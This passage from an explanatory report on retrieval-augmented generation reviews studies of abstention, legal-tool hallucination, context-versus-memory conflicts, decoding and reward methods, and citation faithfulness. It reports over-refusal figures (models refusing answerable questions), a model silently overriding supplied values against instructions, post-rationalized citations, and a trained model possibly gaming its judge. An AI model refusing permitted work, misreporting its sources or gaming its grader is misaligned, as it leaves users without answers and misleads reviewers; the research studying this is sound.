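| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

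When the passages were insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time but still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model with good passages but among the least reliable without them, so a test that supplied only good passages would have missed the problem. The results come from a small set of questions and 2024 models, and current models may behave quite differently.

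Supplying documents can also make a model less willing to abstain. In another of the experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents should let a model answer more questions, but the rise in wrong answers is worrying. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no passages and on 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure seems to cover only the questions for which the search did badly, which may be harder than average, so the passages may not account for the whole increase.

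On larger benchmarks, leading models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose passages lacked enough information. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, filled a small gap with their own knowledge, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Such answers may satisfy a consumer, but an auditor would have no support on file for them.

Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. This raised accuracy on the questions it did answer by 2–10%. They had less success training a small Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. On one benchmark, its rate of wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%.

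### Commercial legal research tools

Law firms were early customers for commercial RAG, and some vendors made strong claims for their products. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three retrieval products on 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not pick ones that made the products look bad.

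The Stanford-led team reviewed every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They called an answer incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave no sources for its key claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
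| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. LexisNexis's slogan was defensible only in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Outside the main test, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten and returned a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the embeddings matched the query to this case because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times.

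The products have changed since 2024, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The nearest thing to a follow-up is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The AI products scored within four points of one another and did at least as well as the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). Alexi, one of the vendors, said in a Business Wire release that it was 80% accurate, against 71% for the lawyers, and 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. The report can't show whether the products in the Stanford study improved because, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted, the market leaders were absent.

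In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods, BM25 or an embedding model called E5, with one of four language models. They analysed the systems' answers to 317 questions about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8%, for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, to 48%, for E5 with the small Llama 3.1 8B on the GDPR.

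The better search method depended on the model. With GPT-5, BM25 led to fewer faulty answers than E5 on both laws, while the reverse was true with GPT-4. A company would therefore need to test a search method together with the model that will process the results.

Long answers also gave more room for error. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, only 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but answers averaged about 18 claims, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Das and colleagues found similar patterns on 142 further questions written by legal experts. Their separate count of contradicted claims warrants more caution because, on the civil code, four of the eight systems had more answers with a contradicted claim than with any unsupported claim, even though contradicted claims should also count as unsupported.

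### Superseded versions and the wrong company

A passage can match a question closely and still come from a document that no longer applies. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches from the case *Arturo D.* as good law, but cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule. A court that overturns a rule generally has to describe it, so the two decisions probably share much of their wording.

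Hiding outdated sources can make errors harder to catch. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the product may have written the sentence first and then suppressed the citation because the case had a warning flag. If so, readers lost the citations for the claims that most needed checking.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a real authority supports a legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the status of the source. The same reasoning applies to company reports. If the Leeds company's draft and final annual reports differ only in the headcount, BM25 and embeddings will give the two passages almost the same score. The practical remedy is to label each passage with its company, period, version and status, and to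 exclude the wrong ones before ranking the rest. This works only if someone has kept the versions separate.

In finance, retrieval often returns passages about the wrong company because companies describe their accounts in much the same words. One question in Lunyakin's experiment asked for Amazon's net income in its 2019 financial year. BM25 gave its highest score, 31.59, to a page from Nike's annual report. The correct Amazon page came second with 31.58, and a page from American Water Works came third.

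### Keyword search against a graph

Lunyakin's graph links each piece of evidence to its page, filing and company. His full version also has an ontology, here a defined set of financial concepts and periods and the relationships between them. For the Amazon question, the system started from the entries for Amazon, net income and the 2019 financial year. It followed links outwards, dropped weak connections, and rejected any evidence from another company. It then ranked the remaining evidence by a score based 45% on keyword similarity and 55% on the graph's own measures.

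The 145 questions in the test came from FinanceBench, a public benchmark, and the same language model wrote all the answers.

| Method | Correct answers | Citation score | Evidence from the wrong company | Evidence from the wrong period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 4.1% | 0 | – | – |
| BM25 | 11.7% | 0.463 | 16.8% | 23.0% |
| Keyword search with extra weight for financial terms | 11.7% | 0.418 | 20.2% | 25.3% |
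| Graph without the ontology | 10.3% | 0.488 | 0% | 28.2% |
| Graph with the ontology | 11.0% | 0.515 | 0% | 20.5% |

The model answered 17 questions correctly with BM25 and 16 with the graph that used the ontology. Keyword similarity had the largest weight in the graph's ranking, so the two systems probably often gave the model similar text.

Accuracy was low throughout for several reasons. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The automatic scorer accepted only an exact match or an equivalent number, so it rejected correct answers that were worded differently. When a second language model graded 30 answers from each method more leniently, the methods with retrieval scored 23–30%, and the model without documents scored 17%. FinanceBench is also a hard test, and in the 2023 paper that introduced it, GPT-4 Turbo with a retrieval system failed on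 81% of the questions.

A difficult search was probably not the main reason, because the systems chose from only 189 short records instead of searching whole filings. Lunyakin had assembled those records largely from the benchmark's own correct evidence. Finding the right record in a real company's archive would be much harder, and the figures for wrong companies and periods could be quite different there.

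The citation score, which Lunyakin calls traceability F1, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of cited records that are correct and R is the share of correct records that the answer cites. If only one record is correct and an answer cites it along with two others, P = 1/3, R = 1 and the score is 0.5. An average of 0.515 could therefore mean that most answers cite the right source, along with others that a reviewer would have to read and discard. The graph scored 0.052 higher than BM25 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.083). It did better on 23 questions, worse on 4 and the same on 118.

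A correct answer can therefore still be hard to trace. Both systems correctly gave Amazon's net income as $11,588 million. A reviewer of the BM25 answer would have found evidence from Nike and a water company in the file, with only similarity scores to explain it. The graph's file showed the path from the question to the correct Amazon page. It also showed that the second and third pieces of evidence came from Amazon's 2017 accounts, because the system required the company to match but used the year only as a factor in ranking.

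Lunyakin designed the graph system and tested it himself, so independent replication would be valuable. He does report prominently that the system did not improve accuracy, and he excluded from the test the five questions he had used during development. A bigger gap is that he tested neither embeddings nor BM25 with a simple filter on the company's name. Such a filter would probably have removed most of the evidence from other companies without the need to build a graph, and Lunyakin plans to test one. He also plans to strictly require evidence to come from the right reporting period, since about a fifth of his system's evidence came from the wrong one.

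## Keeping the answer to the supplied text

A model may answer from memory even when the search has found the right page. Suppose the Leeds company had 380 employees when developers collected the training text, and its final annual report now correctly gives 412. A model may still write "380" even with the report in its input.

### When memory and text conflict

Attention heads are model components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model produces its next token. Some heads mostly promote what the input contains, and others mostly promote memorised facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which heads swapped roles after a slight change in how much the input conflicted with memorised facts, so switching off the "memory heads" may not reliably keep the answer to the supplied text.

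Experiments differ on how often models answer from their training instead of the supplied passage. In a 2021 paper by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when the passage contradicted it. In a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues, models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap mainly to the passages. Longpre's team swapped one name for another and left the rest of the text unchanged, so the result often looked odd, while Xie's team used fluent new passages.

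Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each paired with one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that condition, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of obscure facts but only 71.0% of famous ones. A system that drafts an answer before searching may create similar conditions.

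Longer passages cause more trouble. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that conflicts between a passage and what a model had learned barely mattered when the model only had to copy a sentence. When the models had to answer questions from the passage and ignore their own knowledge, all six did worse if the two conflicted. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. This drop probably overstates the risk for ordinary business documents, because some of the passages were very far-fetched (in one, a dance party had made the grooves on a moon of Mars).

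Company reports pose a different problem because their figures change every year. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when the facts change over time or are in dispute. A model may therefore repeat an old figure instead of the supplied one. This risk should be higher for a company like Amazon, whose old results appear throughout the training text, than for a small company in Leeds, whose headcount the model is unlikely to have memorised.

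### Input the model "does not believe"

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, published in September as *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They asked nine open-weight models, ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters, to turn short lists of facts into sentences. The 2,847 lists drew on local Czech and Slovak knowledge. Some were true, some had names or dates swapped for others of the same kind, and some described invented people and places. Each model wrote up every list in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

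Each model also classified every list as true, false or fictional, which the researchers used to measure what it "believed". The largest models were right about half the time. The smallest scored 33–36%, close to chance, so their answers are a poor measure of "belief".

False input made almost no difference to how faithful the texts were. Another model, Kimi K3, graded each text's faithfulness to its list from 1 to 5, and texts based on false lists scored on average only 0.049 lower than those based on matching true lists. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, the gap was 0.177. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi's scores more because they agreed better with those of human graders, but even Kimi scored texts based on true lists somewhat higher than people did, so the real effect may be smaller still.

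The size of the model mattered far more. On true lists, the large models averaged 4.94 and the small ones 3.80. The researchers sorted the errors into six types:

- using the wrong language or copying the list unchanged
- adding unsupported information
- reversing a relationship
- leaving out a fact
- connecting the right names in the wrong way
- adding or substituting a wrong name

Large models added unsupported information to 0.6–0.7% of their texts, whether or not they had classified the list as true. Small models did so in 3.6% of texts when they had classified the list as true, 7.2% when they had classified it as false and 12.8% when they had classified it as fictional. No type of error rose steadily from true to fictional to false lists across all model sizes.

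Errors can be serious even when the average is small. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as an album's release date because the singer had not been born yet. In a company report, a silent correction would leave the reviewer with a figure that doesn't match the file, even if the figure was right.

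### Telling the model to use only its sources

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction such as "Answer only from the documents below, and if they do not contain the answer, say so." The first half works well on simple questions. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, they followed its false sentence practically every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The test used one-sentence documents and only 100 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works.

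Stronger wording may add little for a model that already follows its input. Kochelka and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction to treat every fact as authoritative and avoid corrections and disclaimers. The average score changed by only 0.012 points, and 88% of the texts got the same score.

The second half of the instruction asks the model to abstain when the documents are not enough. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to begin each response with a formal choice between answering and abstaining. When the passages lacked the answer, the models attempted at most 3% of the questions.

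Setiawan then replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same kind, such as changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The other four passages did not contain an answer. The models now answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking them to reason step by step first made little difference. The models had been told to rely on the passages, and the altered passage gave them enough information to answer, though it was false, so the result is less damning than it sounds.

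A second check can catch some of these errors. Setiawan had each model answer again without the passages, and made the system abstain if the model was fairly confident and its two answers disagreed. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the system answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, because a small model's memory is often wrong.

Larger models do much worse at abstaining on realistic requests. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from real company queries, with long instructions about format, tone and how to handle missing information. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right subject but did not contain enough to answer. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined in 42.7% of these cases, and the worst in 6.6%. The requests often ask for several things at once, so a model can give a plausible partial answer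 and fill in the rest, which Setiawan's short questions do not allow.

Miao and colleagues also gave the models documents that contradicted each other. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, pointed out the contradiction in 44.3% of cases. All 13 models spotted conflicts much more often when the request included explicit rules for handling conflicts or gaps, but only two declined significantly more often when information was missing. Contradictions appear in the text, but a model has to infer that something is missing. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so other differences between the requests may partly explain these results.

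Adding more rules gives a model more chances to break one, which may be the instruction to abstain. On requests with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model followed 83.8% of the individual instructions but followed all of them in only 26.8% of its answers.

Models can also abstain too often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their documents so that some no longer had a reliable answer. A model got credit for refusing only if it gave the right reason, such as a contradiction or missing information. The best score was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of answerable questions, against 6.5% for GPT-5. In a company, someone has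 to look up the answer by hand after each needless refusal, and staff who do this often may start to remove the instruction.

All these models are older than the current leaders, which may abstain more accurately. Developers can also train models to abstain instead of asking them to. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains a model on the same question with increasing amounts of evidence: none that helps, part of what it needs, just enough, and more than enough. The model must abstain on the first two and answer on the last two. This seems a better training method than the one in the failed Mistral experiment by Joren and colleagues, because the examples show exactly which piece of evidence turns a refusal into an answer.

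### Changing the probabilities

Developers can also leave the instruction alone and change how the program picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the supplied text and once without it. It then favours tokens that the text has made more likely:

p(token) ∝ p(token with context)^(1+a) / p(token without context)^a

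The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The developer chooses the value of a. If a = 0, the model writes as usual, and larger values give the supplied text more influence. If the text makes no difference to the probabilities, the top and bottom of the fraction cancel and the rule changes nothing.

In the example of the Leeds company's headcount, a = 1 and each figure counts as a single token. The headcount is 412 in the final report, but the model's memorized figure is 380.

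| Figure | With the report | Without it | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 |
| 380 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1 |

The chance of the outdated figure falls from 40% to 10%. Now suppose the model learned the correct figure of 412 in training, and its input is the draft that misprints it as 421. If 421 has a probability of 0.6 with the draft and 0.2 without it, the same calculation raises the chance of the misprint from 60% to 90%, because the rule doesn't take into account which source is right.

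It can also exaggerate a weak signal. If a stray number in the text raises the probability of some figure from 0.001 to 0.05, while the only other candidate falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the rule with a = 1 gives the stray figure a probability of about 0.73. This happens because the rule gives more weight to larger relative increases, and the stray figure's probability rose fifty-fold, though from a very low starting point.

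Shi and colleagues tested the rule on questions whose passages had the right name replaced with a random one. The rule raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. The test counts these answers as correct, although they are false in the real world. With unaltered passages, the model's score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, so the rule also helps when the source is right. Two models that had already trained on those questions got slightly worse.

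Context-Fidelity Boosting, a simpler April 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, only raises the scores of tokens found in the supplied text. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its odds against tokens without a bonus by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If 412 appears in the text and 380 does not, this bonus raises the probability of 412 from 0.6 to about 0.92.

However, annual reports usually print last year's figure next to this year's. If the text contains both 412 and 380, both get the same bonus and their relative odds don't change. The method's first version has this problem because it uses a fixed bonus, and so does the second, which sets the bonus according to how much the text shifts the model's first prediction. A third version gives larger bonuses to tokens that the model is attending to and that are close in meaning to the rest of the text, so it might give the two figures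 different bonuses.

The results depend on whether the text agrees with the model's memory. When they agreed, the third version of boosting had the best accuracy on all three models. With Llama 3 8B, it answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 66.8% for context-aware decoding and 48.4% for AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts a automatically. When the text contradicted the model's memory, the order reversed. AdaCAD gave the answer in the text 86.5% of the time, context-aware decoding 58.5%, and the third version of boosting 32.4%.

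So the method is weakest in the situation that makes such methods necessary. It did better on news summaries, where automatic measures of factual consistency mostly favoured it. Three human annotators also rated its outputs most faithful, at 4.31 out of 5 against 4.03 for AdaCAD. Their sample was half summaries and half conflict questions, so the summaries probably account for most of that lead. The main results leave out ordinary decoding, so it is hard to say how much the method improves on it.

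These models were all fairly old and small, with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. The methods also need access to the model's scores, which vendors of leading closed models generally don't provide in full. A company that buys access to one of those models mostly has to rely on instructions, unless the vendor has trained the model to be faithful to the supplied text.

### Training with a reward for faithfulness

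In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The outcome depends on what the score measures, and rewarding only correct final answers can teach a model to invent its justifications.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, released in February, tested a reward with four parts. Their models had to write a plan, list the documents they would use, reason step by step with citations, and then answer. Simple programs checked the format, compared the listed documents with the benchmark's list of the right ones, and compared the answer with the known correct answer. For the fourth part, a larger language model checked whether:

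- the reasoning followed the plan
- it cited only the listed documents
- the answer followed from the reasoning
- the cited documents supported the claims

The faithfulness reward is the average of these four yes-or-no checks, so an answer with an unsupported claim still earns 0.75 if it passes the other three checks. For the final evaluation, the judge gave a single overall verdict instead.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions that require several documents. In each cell, the first figure is the share of answers that were exactly correct, and the second is the share that the judge rated faithful.

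| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning without the judge's reward | Reinforcement learning with all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% / 58.5% | 31.0% / 51.2% | 51.5% / 82.0% | 53.1% / 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 56.5% / 83.3% | 57.8% / 83.4% | 62.5% / 94.8% | 64.1% / 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9% / 76.9% | 62.7% / 79.0% | 76.5% / 94.7% | 78.2% / 96.8% |

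Training for faithfulness did not reduce accuracy here. Adding the judge's reward improved both faithfulness and accuracy on every test, but only by about two percentage points. Most of the gain in faithfulness came from the three simple rewards, including the one for choosing the right documents. That reward requires training questions for which someone has already identified the right documents, and few companies will have thousands of those.

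The same judge model supplied the reward and the final verdicts, so the trained model may partly have learned to score well with that judge. To check this, two people reviewed 500 of the trained model's answers on MuSiQue, and the judge agreed with them on 93% of the individual checks. This is reassuring, although the reviewers used the judge's own criteria. A version with 0.5 billion parameters learned the format but hardly ever answered correctly, and Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

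Other recent work also finds little conflict between the two goals. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised unsupported reasoning steps, which reduced hallucination while accuracy held steady or improved. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) made the reward for medical questions conditional on faithfulness, and fabricated justifications fell to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used a gate, giving credit for good writing only if a reward model found no hallucination. This prevents good marks on other checks from making up for an invented claim, as they can in an average. A small model's hallucination rate fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, but this was measured by the same reward model that guided the training. On a separate hallucination detection test, the reward model scored 78 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so it may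 have missed some of the remaining hallucinations.

### Errors that a faithful answer keeps

The methods in this section make a model more likely to repeat errors such as the misprinted 421, because they all teach or force it to rely on the supplied text over its memory. For an auditor, an error that a reviewer can trace to the draft is still better than an untraceable figure from the model's memory.

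The model's memory is still useful as a warning. If the model confidently gives a different figure when asked without the file, the system can report the file's figure and flag the disagreement for a person to check. An instruction to avoid all corrections and disclaimers would suppress that warning. The flag will miss many errors, though, because the model usually has no memory of a small company's figures, and its memory may contain the same mistake as the document.

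Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the notes to the accounts say that the Leeds company has a £4.2 million bank loan and has broken a condition of the loan, so the bank can demand immediate repayment. A summary that mentions only the loan is faithful, since the notes support every word, but it would badly mislead a reader deciding whether to lend the company more money. *MedAgent-R1* acknowledges that its check may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. A reward based only on checking for unsupported claims may encourage omissions, because a shorter answer has fewer claims that can fail.

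## Citations and whether the model used the source it cites

With a citation, a reviewer knows which page to open and can check an answer much more quickly. How far the reviewer can rely on the citation depends on how the system produced it.

### How systems produce citations

In the most common citation method, the software numbers the retrieved passages and prompts the model to put a passage number after each sentence. The model generates these numbers like the rest of its text, so it can cite passage 7 when it received only five, or cite passage 2 for a claim that passage 2 contradicts.

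Other systems write the text first and look for sources afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a search program then attached the closest matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, nearly as many as when the model read five passages first (40.4%). But the attached passages supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model cited passages as it wrote.

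A more careful second step can do better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterward on four sets of questions, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On the questions from Gao's team, a method that added citations afterward, with repeated searches and verification, found 75% of the expected sources, while the best comparable method that cited while writing found 37%. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer sources (27% against 74%).

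For most high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. But their FEVER figures, an accuracy score of 94% with only 27% of the right sources found, are hard to reconcile. The score combines the share of citations that are right with the share of right sources found, so a score of 94% requires finding at least 89% of those sources.

Some vendors build citations into the interface that developers use to reach the model. Anthropic's *Citations* describes such a feature for its Claude models. The developer supplies the documents, and software splits them into sentences. The model outputs citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each one into a location in a document and the text found there. In one example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." In response to a question about both colours, the answer "blue" comes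 with a pointer to characters 20 to 36 and the quotation "The sky is blue." For PDFs, the pointer gives page numbers. The feature can't cite scans without extractable text.

The software copies the quotation from the document, so the model can't misquote it. In May 2026, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also says the feature never cites a document that the developer didn't supply, but the model could still mention an invented book in its text.

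A valid pointer proves that the quoted text exists, but not that it supports the claim. A model could write "Headcount rose to 412" and point to "The company employs 412 people", which doesn't mention a rise. Anthropic also warns that when developers extract data from documents, some values may come back without a citation. The pointer works only with the exact file the model received, because characters 20 to 36 may be different text in a later version, so a company that wants to use the pointers as evidence needs to keep that file.

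### Exact quotations that miss part of the claim

Recent models are good at quoting sources exactly but much worse at choosing quotations that support their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about topics such as blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model read sections of clinical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

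| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported by the quotation or by other text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

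All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but most of its claims went beyond what it quoted. For example, it recommended talking to a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the advice to discuss aspirin, but not the 12-week start.

The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read, so most of the claims had a basis but the model quoted too little of it. That is better than inventing the detail, but the reviewer still has to find the rest of the evidence. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, which explains part of the gap between them, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length.

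The language model's verdicts closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. Telling the models to quote support for every point in a claim raised most of their scores but did not close the gap. Real questions may be harder, because Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs so that the guidelines contained the answers. Links to web pages have a similar weakness. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that leading models' links nearly always worked, but the linked pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

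### Citation precision and recall

Gao and colleagues introduced a widely used way to score citations. It measures citation recall, which is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence counts as fully supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, support all of it.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is useful if the passages cited for a sentence together fully support it, and the citation's own passage either supports the sentence by itself or provides support that the other passages lack.

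| Sentence | Cited passages | Full support? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company employs 412 people." | Passage 1 gives the headcount | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "It has a £4.2 million bank loan and has broken one of the loan's conditions." | Passage 2 gives the amount, passage 3 describes the broken condition | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "Its head office is in Leeds." | Passage 1 gives the address, passage 4 is about workplace safety | Yes | 1 of 2 |
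| "Revenue rose by 8% in 2025." | Passage 5 gives revenue for 2025 only | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are useful, so citation precision is 67%.

A system can improve these scores without writing a better answer. Removing the citation from the last sentence would raise precision to 80% but leave the unsupported sentence in place. Removing the whole sentence would also raise recall to 100%, even if the reader needed to know about revenue.

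The rules can also be too strict. They give passage 5 no credit, even though it provides half of what a reader needs to check the revenue claim. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that some sentences don't need a citation, and that the precision rule may penalise answers for citing extra sources.

Researchers also use these two terms differently, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable. Lunyakin, like Saxena and colleagues, uses recall to mean the share of the right sources that the system cites.

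### Whether the model used the source

Precision and recall measure citation support, or whether the cited passages back the claims. They don't show whether the model relied on those passages when it wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the search retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. Citation faithfulness is stricter than answer faithfulness, which requires only that the supplied material supports the answer.

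Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a page that names Berlin. The model may read the answer there and cite the page, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the page because it fits. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Post-rationalization can also produce a citation that doesn't support the claim, such as one to a page about Berlin's nightlife.

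Wallat's team considers citations added in a separate second step unfaithful by design, because the search for a source begins only after the text is written. A model that cites as it writes may be citing faithfully, but this isn't guaranteed.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what inside Llama 3.1 8B causes it to cite a document. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in it. When they strengthened the components involved, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers hardly changed.

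This suggests that partly separate processes may determine whether the model cites a source and what it answers. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that auditing the finished output is not enough. But they studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they could not show how far the two processes overlap.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues also designed an experiment that looks for post-rationalization without examining the inside of the model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, published an improved version in September. It works as follows:

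1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. Software copies four words from one of the sentences and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers again using the altered passages, and the software checks whether the citation has moved to the passage with the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

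Wallat's original experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was a random one. The rate was 57% for relevant passages that it had not cited before and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. Some of these citations might have appeared without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract a control:

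Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage with the planted words, and the second is the share in which it cites the same passage without them. In one test, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question. The model cited the replacement in 37 of 433 cases when it contained the planted words and in 4 of 433 when it didn't. The attributable rate is therefore 8.5% − 0.9%, or about 7.6 percentage points.

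If the altered passage was already in the input and the model had not cited it, the control rate is zero and no other run is needed. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model would repeat its original answer because Khan and Bhuyan had it always choose its most likely next token.

The control matters most when the model had already cited the passage for another sentence. The researchers chose such passages, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 100% without the planted words and 79–90% with them. Without that baseline, 79–90% would look alarming. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the rate attributable to the planted words was 11–20 percentage points.

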